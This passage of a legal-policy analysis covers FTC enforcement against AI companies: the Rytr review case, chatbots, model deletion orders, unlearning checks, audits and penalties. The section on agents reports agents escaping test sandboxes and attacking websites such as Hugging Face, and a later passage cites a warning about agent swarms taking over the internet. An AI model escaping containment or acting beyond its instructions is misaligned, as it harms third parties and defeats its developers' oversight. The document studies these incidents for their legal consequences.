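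The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended its case against the AI writing service Rytr, lists three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

- **The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.** The manufacturer Regina gave retailers a misleading list price, which they repeated to shoppers.
- **The product is inherently deceptive.** For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries.
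- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.** The clockmaker Waltham licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was misleading buyers about who had made its clocks, and did nothing.

A general AI model has many honest uses, so it is not inherently deceptive, and its developer does not normally write its customers' advertisements. Most cases against developers would therefore depend on what they knew.

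Ferguson concedes that the doctrine becomes "less coherent the closer one looks". The FTC sometimes treats the supplier as a deceiver in its own right, which should require a false statement by the supplier, and sometimes as an accomplice, which should require that the supplier knew what the other party was doing. The doctrine also fits the rejected tenant's case poorly, because nobody deceived him. The FTC would probably do better to allege that the screening company or the developer was itself careless, and that this was unfair.

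### The Rytr case

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant for $9 a month, or $29 for unlimited text. According to the FTC's complaint, it offered 43 kinds of writing, including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", and typed a few words. In two cases, the tool added details that the user had not supplied. Given "this product" and "dog shampoo", it produced a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Asked about a roof inspection, it produced a review by a roofer who had used the company for more than two years.

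Twenty-four subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,200 a day. Another generated reviews for particular garage door companies in 13 cities, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie.

In September 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with providing the means and instrumentalities of deception. It also alleged that Rytr's review generator was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use and was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled without having to pay anything. The order banned it for twenty years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose, but let it keep selling the rest of its writing assistant. The commissioners made the order final that December by a vote of three to two. Consumer Reports had supported the settlement,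 arguing that dishonest sellers could easily use the tool to produce fake reviews in bulk.

Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson mainly objected that the majority treated a tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. He argued that this theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards. He compared Rytr with Sony's Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court had refused to treat as a violation of copyright law because it had substantial lawful uses. He added that the complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr had generated. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position* described this as unusual, because the FTC normally uses the doctrine when it also alleges that somebody actually deceived consumers. Ferguson also thought it endangered free speech to punish a company for a tool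 that helps people write.

Ferguson accepted that the FTC can act against the supplier of a tool with both honest and dishonest uses, but only if the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use it unlawfully. He had good evidence that the FTC recognised this limit. Earlier in 2024 it had dropped a clause on means and instrumentalities from its rule against impersonation, after many commenters warned that the clause would punish suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. It then proposed a new version that required knowledge or reason to know.

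In a dissent published in the Federal Register, Holyoak argued that the majority, in charging Rytr with unfairness, had speculated about injury and ignored the tool's benefits. In her example, a dog owner who read Rytr's draft about shampoo might realise that her own dog was shedding more, correct the draft and post a more useful review than she would have written alone. Rytr also offered up to three versions of each draft, which suggested to Holyoak that it expected people to choose and edit.

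The dissenters were right that the FTC should have looked for a published review. But Ferguson's comparison with pencils is weak for this feature. Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr invented the details of reviews and kept records showing that one subscriber had generated 39,200 of them in a month, covering more handbags and watches than anyone could have honest experience of. The FTC might have had a good case if it had found some of the reviews online and alleged that Rytr had reason to know what such subscribers were doing.

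On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then the chair, and the other remaining commissioner, Mark Meador, voted 2-0 to set the order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first step under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told it to review its old orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commissioners found that the facts in the complaint fitted none of the three situations. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing material itself. The tool had an honest use, producing first drafts. Although Rytr's records showed the large volumes, the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews unlawfully. The commissioners also found no adequate allegation of injury, and concluded that an order which corrected no violation could only burden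 the industry. Rytr agreed to the decision, so no court has reviewed either the original theory or the reasons for abandoning it.

In the same week, according to Mondaq, the FTC warned companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the agency is placing the onus on those who publish fake reviews. This approach is easier to defend legally but probably less efficient, because the FTC would have to find the handbag seller, the garage door marketer and hundreds of others one by one. Rytr could have stopped them all by limiting how many reviews a subscriber could generate.

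The case also shows the risk of treating settlements as law, since a developer that redesigned its product after reading the Rytr order would have followed a precedent that lasted about a year. Holyoak objected to the settlement partly because other companies follow such settlements and may change their behaviour for fear of being next. Although she meant this as a criticism, it supports Solove and Hartzog's account of how the FTC's orders influence companies.

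The remaining test, knowledge, inadvertently favours a developer that never examines how customers use its model, because such a developer learns less that the FTC could hold against it. The words "reason to know" reduce this advantage, since a company cannot safely ignore complaints or its own records. But the commissioners did not explain how suspicious a pattern must be before a developer has to look into it.

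### Companion chatbots

Responsibility is easier to assign when a developer deals with the public directly. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC wanted to know how the companies assess the chatbots' safety, how they limit use by children and teenagers and the harm it may do them, and what they tell users and parents about the risks (Fortune, 2025).

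The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect a particular violation. It had used the same power to investigate personalised pricing. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings or brought a case based on them. On 14 October 2026, however, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*).

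The FTC could apply both of its usual theories, deception and unfairness, to such a chatbot. If a company tells parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers without testing it with teenagers, that is an ordinary unsubstantiated claim. An unfairness case does not require a claim, and a risk to a child's health can count as substantial injury. A parent cannot easily avoid a risk that arises in a private conversation. The FTC would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a teenager was already unhappy, and weigh that harm against the comfort other users get.

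Rytr's main defence, that somebody else decided what to do with the text, is of little use here because the company's own system produces the words and delivers them to the child.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps using other software, for example by searching websites and then writing and running code. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their sandboxes and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

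Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson criticised people who talk about agents as if they were human, because such talk shields companies from liability for results the companies caused. Ferguson said that when somebody directs a tool and the tool obeys, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

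This is plainly right about an agent that follows its instructions. A company that instructs an agent to post fake reviews is as responsible as one that instructs an employee to do so. But Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agents in the 2026 incidents had gone beyond their instructions. Negligence is the better argument for liability in those cases. Someone who operates a dangerous machine has to take reasonable care that it does not hurt people, whether or not they intended what it did.

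Section 5 suits that argument better than hacking law does because the FTC does not have to prove intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking law is not well equipped to deal with agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and a developer whose agent broke into a website unprompted may not have intended that.

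Ferguson's remarks are more consistent with his dissent in the Rytr case than Zweifel-Keegan's contrast between them suggests. Rytr's customers decided whether to publish a review, while OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a shop asks an agent to collect its competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to get them. The shop gave a lawful instruction, and the developer had no reason to suspect this customer. If the FTC applied only its reasoning in Rytr, it might hold neither liable. If it applied the reasonableness standard from its data security cases, it would ask what low-cost precautions each could have taken. The developer could have stopped the agent from using passwords it found by accident, and the shop could have given it access only to public pages. Both might be at fault, as several parties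 often are in the endorsement cases.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need permanent records of who authorised each task, what the agent was allowed to do and what limits applied. One remark at a conference does not create a duty to keep those records. But the FTC has criticised GoDaddy for keeping poor logs, so a company that could not reconstruct what its agent did would be in a weak position.

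### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation began in the summer. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major action by a US regulator since the reports of rogue AI.

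On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The only known account of their contents comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Curi, a reporter at Axios. According to that person, each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the FTC plans to make senior executives testify.

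All of these requests have precedents in the FTC's earlier work:

| What the FTC reportedly wants | Closest precedent | What the documents might show |
|---|---|---|
| Records of security incidents | Wyndham, which hackers broke into three times | Whether the company could foresee the next incident |
| Safeguards | GoDaddy and Rite Aid | Whether it skipped a cheap, familiar precaution |
| Marketing materials | Evolv and Workado | Whether it had evidence for its claims about safety |
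| Privacy policies | GeoCities and GoodRx | Whether it used or shared data in ways it had promised not to |
| Testimony from executives | Drizly, whose chief executive the order also covered | Who knew about a problem and decided not to fix it |

The FTC can combine a company's internal records with its public statements. If an internal report warned that agents could leave the sandbox, and the company's website later described its testing as secure, the report would help the FTC prove both carelessness and deception.

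The FTC also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which cites CBS. In October, Curi reported that demands to outside AI organisations would follow later. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR beside the two companies in its headline, so it is not clear whether METR is a suspect or mainly a witness. It would be a useful witness, since a contractor's warnings helped the FTC's case against Illuminate and a vendor's warnings helped its case against Rite Aid. The danger is that developers will tell evaluators less, or ask them to put less in writing, if the evaluators' reports can become evidence for the government.

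An investigation does not establish that anybody broke the law. The FTC has not said publicly which conduct it is examining, and no charge or further step appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Voluntary commitments as public promises

The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, leading technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety at the White House. Coverage that Zweifel-Keegan links to calls the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can sue a company merely for breaking them. He argues that the FTC can still enforce them.

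The legal route is the one the FTC took with privacy policies, where breaking a promise can be deceptive even if the promise was voluntary. The agency has applied the same reasoning to schemes that companies join by choice. For example, it charged GoDaddy, among other things, with falsely claiming to follow rules on European data.

Suppose a developer publicly commits to testing every new agent in an isolated environment before release, and then skips the test for one product. The FTC would have to establish several things:

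- **A definite claim.** "We test every agent in isolation" is a claim that the FTC can check. "We take safety seriously" is much harder to use, although the FTC did read a general statement about security by Eli Lilly as a promise of appropriate precautions.
- **A claim to consumers.** The executives made their commitments at the White House, and a developer could argue that it was addressing the government. That argument becomes weak once the company repeats the commitment on its website or in a sales presentation.
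- **A false impression.** Companies sometimes change their plans honestly. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer never intended to run the tests, or went on advertising them after it had stopped.
- **Materiality.** The FTC would presume that an express commitment matters to customers, and a business that lets an agent into its computers would obviously care whether anyone had tested it.

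Deception is the easier theory for a regulator that wants to act before a serious accident, because the FTC would not have to prove that the untested agent hurt anyone. But the FTC could enforce only the promises the company had chosen to make.

### Victims, testing and the missing standard

An unfairness case does not depend on a promise, but the FTC would have to show that the developer's conduct injured consumers or was likely to. It is not a serious obstacle if the victims of a runaway agent are not the developer's customers. Visitors to the websites of GoDaddy's customers had no contract with GoDaddy, and Rite Aid's employees searched people who had bought nothing. The greater difficulty is that some victims may not be consumers. Hugging Face is a company, though the FTC could point to its users if the attack exposed their data or interrupted a service they relied on. The FTC would have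 much more trouble if an agent only misused a government website, as Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had done.

Some of the harm also occurred before there was a product to sell. A developer would not be very convincing if it argued that testing an unreleased model is research and not a practice "in or affecting commerce", because it is testing something it hopes to sell and the attack reaches other businesses over the internet. BJ's could not have escaped liability by calling its card files an internal matter. A deception case is harder to bring over testing before release, though, because the company may have told the public nothing about its experiments.

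The FTC would then have to define reasonable containment. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 tests a year and an agent escapes in one of every 10,000. An escape is very unlikely in any single test, but the developer should expect about 20 a year, much as a large chain of shops should expect some false alerts. If one escape in twenty causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year. Stricter isolation that prevented nine out of ten escapes would save $900,000 a year. If it cost $300,000 a year, the developer would be careless not to use it.

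These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones that the industry accepts. Engineers had agreed for years that default passwords were dangerous before the FTC sued anyone for using them. Containing agents is a newer problem, and an agent that can find unexpected ways out may defeat a precaution that looked adequate the day before. Isolation also has a drawback that encryption does not. A developer that cuts an agent off from the internet entirely learns less about how the agent will behave once customers connect it. The FTC would have the strongest case against a developer that left working passwords where an agent could find them, kept no records, or repeated a test after an escape without changing anything.

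The formula is least helpful for the disasters that worry people most. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet, the Associated Press reported. The LabMD case left open whether a large but unlikely harm is enough for an unfairness claim, so Section 5 is better suited to frequent, moderate harm than to a rare catastrophe.

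Enforcement may also lead developers to promise and disclose less. Lawyers who have read the FTC's demands might advise clients to replace specific testing commitments with general statements about responsibility, as companies did when they wrote vague privacy policies. They might also advise against publishing incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many of theirs themselves and the FTC is now asking for the documents.

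Developers also face pressure to disclose more. Businesses that buy agents may insist on specific assurances in contracts, and a developer that hid an attack on somebody else's website would risk a more serious legal case when the victim found out. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, according to Curi. If that requirement is enforceable, or if Congress passes one of the AI bills before it, developers will gain less by keeping quiet.

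## Remedies: deleting models, banning uses, audits and money

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It relies mainly on other remedies. It can order a company to delete models it has built, ban it from using a technology, or require audits for years. In some cases it can also obtain money.

### Orders to delete models

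Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted to predict American voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they had liked. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a university researcher whose app paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook data. Half of the participants at first refused to share it. The app then promised not to download "your name or any other identifiable information", but collected their Facebook user IDs anyway, as Phillips explained in *Opinion of the Commission* (2019). About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan trained an algorithm on participants' answers to estimate personality from likes alone, which let him score friends who had never taken the survey.

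The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data and "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. Deleting the data alone would have left the company with the algorithm, which was much of what it had wanted. The case rested on an ordinary claim of deception. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not contest the case, so the order had little effect on it.

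Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, had more to lose. It used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses under another name (JOLT Digest). The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the faces of Ever's users. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two lawyers in private practice, thought this was the first time the FTC had made a company delete intellectual property built from data obtained in violation of Section 5, although the Cambridge Analytica order had already required such a deletion on paper.

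In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight, to delete algorithms. The FTC did not need to allege that the companies had lied, because federal law on children's online privacy requires a parent's consent before a company collects a child's data. That law also allows fines for a first violation, and the companies paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that the FTC had not previously demanded the deletion of algorithms under that law.

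| Company | What it had to destroy | Legal theory | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data, and algorithms or equations that came from it | Deception | 10 days |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from closed accounts, facial data from users who had not consented, and models trained on users' faces | Deception | 30 days for the photos, 90 for the rest |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without valid parental consent, and models built with it | Breach of the children's privacy law | 90 days for the models |
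| Rite Aid, 2023 | Pictures from its facial recognition system, and models derived from them | Unfairness | 45 days |

In 2026 the FTC reached a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) explains that the FTC treated this as a simple breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. The settlement covered OkCupid and an affiliate, Match Group Americas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). Clarifai, which had trained models on the photos, was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. But Clarifai certified to the agency in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models, according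 to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It did not say how long it had used the models.

### Whether deletion is proportionate

Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair in early 2021, justified the Everalbum order by comparing it to the FTC's efforts to make companies give up money they earn by deceiving customers. Weil (2021) quotes her as saying that a company that misuses people's data should likewise give up "the benefits—here, the algorithms". Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the order a "course correction". Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* contrasts it with the FTC's earlier settlement with Google and YouTube, which let them keep what they had developed from children's data. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, argued that a company still using a model built from misused data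 is keeping the gains from its misconduct.

Deleting an unlawfully trained model takes away only the company's future gains from it. Suppose a company earns $2 million a year from such a model, and the FTC has it deleted after five years. Unless the order also takes money, the company keeps the $10 million it has already earned. Deletion therefore deters best when the FTC acts quickly or the model is the company's main asset.

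For a large general model, deletion may be far too severe. Suppose a developer spends $500 million training one, and a ten-thousandth of the training data is unlawful. If all the data contributed equally, the unlawful part accounts for $50,000 of the cost. Under Everalbum's definition, the developer would still have to destroy the whole model, and innocent customers would lose a service they relied on.

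On the other hand, if the FTC spared expensive models, a company could protect itself by mixing unlawful data into its largest model. Some data also contributes more than its size suggests, and a small set of medical records might be the only reason a model can recognise a rare disease. A sensible compromise would be to let the developer keep the model for a limited time, but require it to leave the data out of the next version and pay for what it gained in the meantime. However, the FTC often has no power to demand that payment.

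No court appears to have ruled on whether the FTC can impose model deletion on a company that opposes it, though a developer that stood to lose a $500 million model would have good reason to contest the order. *FTC Stakeholder Perspectives* (Szóka and Owens, 2017), from TechFreedom, a think tank critical of the agency, cites a count in which about 73% of FTC enforcement actions ended in consent decrees, and puts the share in technology cases at almost 100%. The Cambridge Analytica decision was not a settlement, but nobody argued the other side, and the opinion's discussion of remedies gives no separate reason for destroying algorithms.

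### Tracing the data and proving that it has gone

A company can delete the right models only if it knows which ones used the data. Suppose it trains model A on unlawful photos. It then makes model B by fine-tuning A, which means training it further on new, lawful photos. B starts from what A learned, so the company has developed B partly from the unlawful photos. It also trains model C from scratch to imitate A's answers. C never processed the photos but learned from a model that did, so lawyers could argue about whether an Everalbum-style order covers it. Without records of what went into each model, the company may not know that B and C are related to A. Customers who are not bound by the order may also own copies of these models, or other models built from them.

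The FTC's main proof of deletion is the company's sworn statement. Such statements can be unreliable, as the Cambridge Analytica case shows. After newspapers reported in December 2015 that the company was using Facebook data, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete it. Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified that they had, but Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data. Lying to the FTC under oath is perjury, so people should be less willing to lie to it than to Facebook, but the agency may never discover the lie. Everalbum also had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC said it would publish the report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

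Researchers have tried machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, as an alternative to destroying whole models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model trained without that data. Retraining from scratch meets that standard, but *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) points out that it takes a lot of money and computing. Another method divides the training data into parts and keeps intermediate versions of the model, so the developer has less to retrain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds even this prohibitively expensive for large language models.

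Developers therefore use approximate methods, which adjust the finished model. Ideally they would compare the result with a retrained model, but Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) explain in *Position* that this is computationally infeasible at large scale. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as asking the model questions about the deleted material.

A model can pass a test of whether it has forgotten data just by learning to refuse questions about that data. Yoon and colleagues report that rephrasing a question, or giving the model a little more training, often brings supposedly forgotten content back. The model may also keep a skill it learned from the data. In their example, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use. Afterwards the model may no longer answer those problems but still be good at mathematics because of them, so the developer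 would keep most of the benefit.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) concludes that checking a model's outputs cannot by itself show that the influence of deleted data is gone, and that an inspector with access to the model's internals can judge this far more accurately. An FTC order would have to guarantee that access.

Even good tests of whether a company has removed data give only probabilities. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who runs several independent tests and treats a single failure as a violation. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of catching a company that has not removed the data. Ten tests would catch it 89% of the time. But if each test also wrongly fails an honest company 2% of the time, an honest company would fail at least one of the ten 18% of the time. With results like these alone,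 the FTC would struggle to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as the Eleventh Circuit required in LabMD's case.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the certifiability of most unlearning methods "poorly understood". *PURGE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method but acknowledges that it lacks the formal guarantee regulators may eventually require. It adds that a company could misuse unlearning to remove evidence of bias or of a model's origin. For now, unlearning is a reasonable way to limit the harm from a model that the FTC has decided not to destroy, but it is poor evidence that a company has obeyed an order to delete one.

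A ban on using a technology avoids most of these difficulties. The FTC's five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, for example, did not require anyone to work out which photographs had trained which model. But a ban prevents careful and useful applications, and it leaves competitors free to use the same software. It suits a tool with one risky purpose better than a general model with many harmless uses.

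### Facebook's outside assessors

When the FTC lets a company keep using a system, it often relies on outsiders to check on the company. Its best-known attempt was with Facebook, which in 2012 settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then let others see it. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years.

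The accounting firm Facebook hired, PwC, found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. That period included December 2015, when Facebook learned from the press what Cambridge Analytica had done and demanded that it delete the data. The affair eventually involved information about 87 million users, according to Firstpost.

In July 2019 the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had repeatedly broken the 2012 order. The agency said Facebook's settings and disclosures had misled people about what they were sharing with apps their friends downloaded, and that the company had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

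The assessments missed this partly because PwC examined whether Facebook had suitable controls and followed them, and could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers said. Until 2015, Facebook's own systems let existing apps, including Kogan's, collect data about users' friends. An assessor could therefore find that Facebook was following its procedures while an app took data from millions of people who had never used it.

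Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the 2019 case, and a federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The new order created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of new products before launching them, and to report within 30 days any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The assessor now had to gather facts and run tests instead of relying mainly on management, and the FTC could remove an assessor it did not trust.

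In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Meta (formerly Facebook). The FTC also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and of misrepresenting some app developers' access to private data. It proposed to tighten the order again, partly by forbidding Meta to profit from data about users under 18. Meta disputed the accusations and challenged the proceeding in court. Two district judges declined to stop the proceeding, in November 2023 and March 2024, but it does not appear to have produced a final decision. The stricter assessments gave the FTC better information, but the agency still could not act on it quickly.

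### What an algorithm audit would need

An auditor of a tenant-screening system would have to check what happened to applicants as well as whether the company had a policy on accuracy. She could draw a random sample of reports that contained a criminal record and compare each record with court files. If 1% of those reports described the wrong person, as Davone Jackson's did, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. She should choose the sample herself, because a company that chose it could leave out the doubtful cases.

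She would also need a standard set in advance. PwC could conclude that Facebook's controls gave "reasonable assurance" without anyone having decided how much unwanted sharing was too much. An order could instead require the screening company to keep wrong matches below one in 1,000 and to correct any wrong match within a week of finding it. Checking so low a rate would take a much larger sample, because 300 reports from a company exactly at the limit would have only about a 26% chance of including a wrong match.

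Facebook's two-year audit schedule would be too slow for software that changes every few weeks. A new version can introduce errors the day after an auditor approves the old one, so the order should require a new test after any major change and prompt reports of serious mistakes. It would also help if the auditor kept a copy of each version tested. If a tenant complained later, the auditor could then establish whether the company had changed the system since the test.

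Lin and colleagues argue that an auditor should announce how intensively she will inspect. In their model, committing to this publicly leaves both her and the company better off, because the company can adjust its conduct before she finds a violation. The model deals with unlearning, not tenant screening, and assumes that companies calculate the risks carefully. But the FTC could easily try the idea by publishing how often auditors will test while keeping secret which decisions they will examine.

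The company under the order normally pays for all this. The cost may be trivial for Meta but not for a small screening company, so the FTC should limit the most expensive tests to systems that can do serious harm.

### What the FTC can still collect

Before 2021 the FTC often obtained money by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section authorises injunctions, but for decades judges had also used it to make companies give up their profits or repay customers. In 2019 the FTC filed 49 complaints in federal court and 21 in its own tribunal, according to EPIC's *What the FTC Could Be Doing (But Isn't) To Protect Privacy* (2021).

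The Supreme Court ended the FTC's use of Section 13(b) to obtain money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies made deceptive short-term loans, to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the section authorizes injunctions but not payments. Congress had provided for payments elsewhere in the Act, with more conditions, and the FTC could not use the injunction clause to avoid them.

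The FTC's main alternative for getting refunds after a first violation of Section 5 is slow. It has to win a final order in its own tribunal, then sue and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard might cover a company that lied about its training data, but probably not one that honestly but carelessly failed to test its software. People harmed in a case like Rite Aid's would therefore have little prospect of compensation through the FTC.

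The FTC can collect money more easily when a company breaks a specific rule, such as the one on consumer reviews, or a statute with its own penalties. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, allows penalties of up to $4,983 per violation. Companies can also agree to pay, as Cox Media Group and two other firms did in August 2026.

The FTC can fine companies that knowingly copy a practice it has condemned in an earlier decision, as long as that decision was not a settlement, but it has rarely done so. It once used this power against shops that sold rayon as bamboo. It sent dozens of retailers a summary of its earlier decisions, and four of those that carried on paid a total of $1.26 million. EPIC reports that this was the only time the FTC had used the power in the decade to 2021. Few decisions about algorithms qualify, because nearly all the cases ended in settlements. The Cambridge Analytica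 decision might qualify. If it does, a company that knowingly used the same kind of lie to collect training data would risk a fine.

The maximum civil penalty for breaching an FTC order or rule is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The cap did not rise with inflation in 2026 because the White House budget office told agencies to keep their 2025 levels, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

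A single penalty of $53,088 is tiny for a large company. Match Group, which owns OkCupid, had revenue of roughly $3.5 billion in 2025, so it took in that much about every eight minutes. A penalty for every day of a year-long breach would come to $19.4 million, or about two days' revenue. But if a court counted each of three million photos as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $159 billion, which no judge would impose. The size of a penalty depends much more on how the FTC and the court count violations than on the cap per violation.

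Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. OkCupid and Match paid nothing for handing over the photos because, unlike Facebook, they were not yet under an FTC order. Their settlement puts them under one for twenty years.

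## The limits of the FTC's power and the alternatives to it

Section 5 does not cover many of the organisations that make automated decisions about people, so higher penalties would make no difference to them. The FTC has struggled to write lasting rules even where it has authority. Since June 2026, the President has also been able to dismiss its commissioners for any reason.

### Who is exempt from Section 5

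Congress left several industries to other regulators. The FTC cannot use Section 5 against banks, federal credit unions or airlines. Common carriers, which are businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone on equal terms, are also exempt. In 2018 a federal appeals court read that exemption narrowly and let the FTC sue AT&T over mobile data, which was not a common carrier service at the time of the conduct. A 1945 law leaves insurance to the states to the extent that they regulate it, and all of them do. The FTC could therefore stop General Motors from supplying driving data, but it had little authority over the insurance formulas that used the data.

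Most non-profit organisations, including many hospitals and universities, are also exempt, because the FTC Act covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or their members'. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that the Act does not apply to a state acting as a government, so Section 5 did not protect the people whom Michigan falsely accused of fraud because of its software.

The FTC can sometimes act against a supplier when it cannot act against the customer. For example, it could sue Evolv, but not the public schools that bought Evolv's weapon scanners. Similarly, it could sue a company that sells credit-scoring software to banks, but not the banks themselves.

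Job applicants are harder for the FTC to protect, because the unfairness test requires an injury to "consumers" and someone who applies for a job is not buying anything. The FTC has nevertheless protected people looking for work. In 2017, for example, Uber paid $20 million to settle charges that it had exaggerated what its drivers earned. But those were deception cases, based in Uber's case on claims it had made to drivers. To protect an applicant whom a hiring program silently rejects, the FTC would need the unfairness theory, and a court might well give "consumers" its ordinary meaning. The applicant has firmer protection if the employer used an outside background report, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act expressly covers reports for employment.

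| Decision | Who usually makes it | Does Section 5 apply? | Other main source of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage application | Bank | No | Bank regulators and fair lending law |
| Online loan | Non-bank lender | Yes | Fair lending law |
| Rental application | Private landlord, with a screening company | Yes, to both | Credit reporting and fair housing law |
| Job application | Private employer | Unsettled | Employment discrimination law |
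| Car insurance premium | Insurer | Mostly no | State insurance regulators |
| Air fare | Airline | No | Department of Transportation |
| University admission | Non-profit or public university | Mostly no | Civil rights law |
| Benefit fraud alert | State agency | No | The Constitution and state law |
| Shoplifting alert | Retailer | Yes | State privacy law, in some states |

### Why the FTC has no rule on algorithms

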